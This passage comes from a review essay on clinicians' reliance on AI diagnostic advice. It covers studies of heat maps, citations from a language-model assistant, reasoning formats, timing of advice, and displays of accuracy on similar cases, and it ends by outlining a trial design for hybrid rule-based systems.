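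An earlier report of the trial, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), gives a better reason to credit the annotations. It found that annotated advice reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that did show bleeding. It also found that under-reliance did more damage overall than over-reliance. That second result depends partly on the trial's design, because each reader saw 40 scans with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. A reader who rejected right advice at the same rate as she followed wrong advice would make four times as many errors of under-reliance as of over-reliance.

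Other studies have had similar results. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart tracings. AI advice raised average accuracy by only two percentage points. Appropriate reliance was well below 50%, mostly because people ignored good advice.

The brain-scan trial makes the null results look easier to dismiss than they are. In that trial, one of the more rigorous studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and a heat map. When the heat map led them to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. If the other changes were improvements, every 100 changes added a net 38 correct decisions, so the 0.8-point gain means that the heat maps changed only about two decisions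 in a hundred.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* included only studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no difference and two found a decline. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits in a larger share of studies, 38 of 53, but it counted displays of the system's uncertainty as well as explanations, and some of the benefits were easier interpretation rather than better diagnosis. In 22 of the 53, some styles of explanation increased mental effort or caused over-reliance, so at least seven studies found both benefits and problems.

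These figures probably mean that explanations help a little on average, but too little for many of the experiments to detect, and that the effect varies a lot with the setting.

### Cited sources and written reasoning

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

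The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Physician's view of the citations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
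| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Physicians were much more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when its citation seemed to support it. This resembles the persuasive explanation in the invented example, but it isn't a clean test because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign which answers had supporting citations. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in its source.

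The counts also give the missing benchmark, CORA's own accuracy. It was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher by always following it. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times and dropped a correct answer after wrong advice only 17 times. However, these were exam questions, whose answers depend on knowledge that a textbook search can supply, whereas on a ward the physician also sees the patient.

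A system can support a wrong answer with a real source that doesn't apply to the patient's test. Suppose it diagnoses diabetes in a woman with a glucose of 140, citing a real guideline with a cutoff of 126. That cutoff is for fasting glucose, but hers is a two-hour reading, for which the cutoff is 200. A hurried doctor could check the citation, find the number and accept the wrong diagnosis.

Written explanations may be more persuasive than pictures. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested text, heat maps and both together on chest X-rays, with advice and explanations that were sometimes wrong. Text alone led the health workers to over-rely on the AI, and adding heat maps reduced this over-reliance. DHInsights describes an experiment with skin images in which explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong.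 If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 61% of the time (21.1 / 34.5). A company could then truthfully advertise an average gain even though its explanations made people worse at noticing errors.

The form of the text also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested several forms on radiologists. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and the most appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

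Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should discourage asking models for reasons to show users. The paper reports no experiment. They write that text such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" resembles human thinking, so users can come to see the system as a mind. Users don't defer to it for that reason alone, since people don't defer to every human, but they do if they also believe it knows more than they do. This deference may spread from tasks the system does well to tasks it does badly. They cite evidence that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to the sources, and that explanations with random content can still raise trust.

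The radiology experiment is evidence against a blanket rule, because the radiologists did best with the format that Lack and colleagues distrust. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a model's written reasoning may misdescribe how it reached the answer and still be an argument that a radiologist can compare with the scan. For example, she can check whether a lesion has the smooth edge described in the text. The danger is greater when the reader can't check the steps, or when the explanation is a summary that contains none.

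### Expertise, timing and format

Junior clinicians don't always gain more from AI than experts do. According to *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, AI helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. In two studies, experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. In another study, explanations of low-certainty recommendations helped experts but not non-experts, presumably because judging a doubtful case takes knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply.

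This may explain why non-radiologists benefited so much in the 2023 chest X-ray study. They were more willing to accept a marked finding, and every marked finding was real. In a hospital, the same willingness would also lead them to accept the system's mistakes.

Timing affects how much work an explanation causes and whether anyone uses it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, a slow task on which experts often disagree. Each scored about 12 hours of recordings, some by hand, some with a black-box model, and some with a transparent version that showed the model's confidence, its cutoff and the signals that contributed most to each detection. They had the model's help either from the start or afterward, as a check on their own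 scoring.

Transparent help given as a final check improved the median score for finding individual awakenings by about 30% over black-box help. However, it took longer than having help from the start, which most participants preferred. Seven of the eight participants were willing to adopt the system with minor or no changes.

Eight people are too few to say much about clinicians in general. The researchers also measured participants' agreement with the clinical scoring standard used to train the model, so a participant who followed the model would tend to score well. The transparent version differed from the black box in several ways, so the confidence scores may have helped more than the explanations of the signals.

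Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice seems to protect them from over-reliance, but it can also make them defend that answer against good advice. The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* decided first, and their main problem was ignoring the AI. Kraft and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people often followed wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think. A hospital might therefore choose the order based on which error is more common and more dangerous in the task.

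### Whether the clinician can check the advice

These differences make more sense if explanations help mainly by making the AI's answer easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they rarely let people verify its answer. An outline around a suspected bleed shows a radiologist where to look, so she can judge the spot herself, but a heat map that covers half a lung gives her almost nothing to confirm or refute.

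Checking the advice also has to take less time than doing the task from scratch. In the brain-scan trial, readers given correct annotated advice were 1.8 seconds faster per scan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They still looked at the scan, but were more likely to find what was there.

Patient A's doctor can confirm in seconds that the patient's BMI is 33, that her glucose is 140 and that both exceed the rule's cutoffs. This shows that the system applied the rule correctly, but not that patient A will develop diabetes. Patient C's doctor has even less to check, because the system's answer is a probability and nobody will know for years whether patient C develops the disease.

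A doctor can confirm a diagnosis by checking the findings only if the rule defines the diagnosis, as it does for grades of diabetic eye disease. If the rule estimates a risk, the doctor has to rely on how often the rule was right in the past.

Afroogh and colleagues conclude more generally that expert certification should replace explaining a black box to its users. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and clinicians could then rely on its consistent, verifiable performance without understanding its mechanism. Certification would help patient C's doctor more than a merely plausible explanation would. But it covers the system's average performance, so she would still have to decide whether the system is wrong about patient C.

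### Showing how the system did on similar cases

A display can help with that by reporting how often the system was right about similar patients. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested the idea on 272 US adults recruited online, who predicted whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI helper was a random forest that was right 80% of the time. One group worked without it, and four groups saw its predictions with different amounts of information:

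- the prediction alone
- a statement that the AI was 80% accurate overall
- the model's confidence in each prediction
- the AI's accuracy for similar people, along with the overall figure

The researchers found the similar people by training a decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong. Each branch of the tree formed a group. In medicine, such a tree might show that a diabetes model was right about 19 of 20 women like patient B but only 13 of 20 women like patient C.

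People made better decisions when they saw any information about the AI's performance, even just its overall accuracy, than when they saw none. The two displays that varied from case to case also helped people tell when to trust a prediction, which makes sense because an overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Showing accuracy for similar people seemed to help slightly more with this than showing the model's confidence.

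The test was fairly demanding. Eight of the AI's 40 predictions were wrong, and for four of those the researchers chose cases in which the displayed confidence or accuracy was misleadingly high. But the participants were laypeople who could earn a small bonus, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors rarely do. The tree that sorted the cases was only 66% accurate at predicting the forest's mistakes, so a hospital would have to check that its groups of "similar patients" differ in how often the model is right.

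### Hybrids remain almost untested

A decision tree that predicts where a black box will fail is a rule base, and a display like this would be easy to add to a hybrid. But hardly any of the experiments on clinicians' decisions test a system whose output depends on both rules and a learned model. The scoping review of 45 studies included only systems with a learned or pattern-recognizing component, so hybrids could have qualified. But 29 of its studies used images or video, 12 used simulated AI, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

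The closest evidence is indirect. Van der Waa and colleagues showed rules to laypeople, not clinicians. Chu and colleagues showed decision trees to clinicians, but only as one format for a conversational AI's explanation, and on cases the doctors mostly got right anyway. The clinicians in Bangladesh preferred rules with SHAP, but nobody measured whether they caught more of the system's errors.

A useful trial would give two groups of clinicians identical predictions for the same patients. One group would see only the predictions. The other would also see the matching rule for patients like A and the words "no rule applies" for patients like C. Comparing the groups would show whether an exact rule helps clinicians reject wrong predictions for patients like A, and whether seeing readable reasons for other patients makes them more or less careful with the black box for patients like C.

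Such a trial would have to be large, because over-reliance can be measured only when the system is wrong and the clinician was right. This happened in 48 of 736 decisions in the CORA study, so the estimate that physicians rejected wrong advice 65% of the time could be off by about 14 points either way. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 350 such cases, or some 5,400 decisions. At 16 questions each, that means about 340 physicians for a single display. Researchers can manage with fewer physicians by making the system wrong more often, as in the brain-scan and mammography studies, but clinicians who notice the extra errors may become warier than they would be at work.
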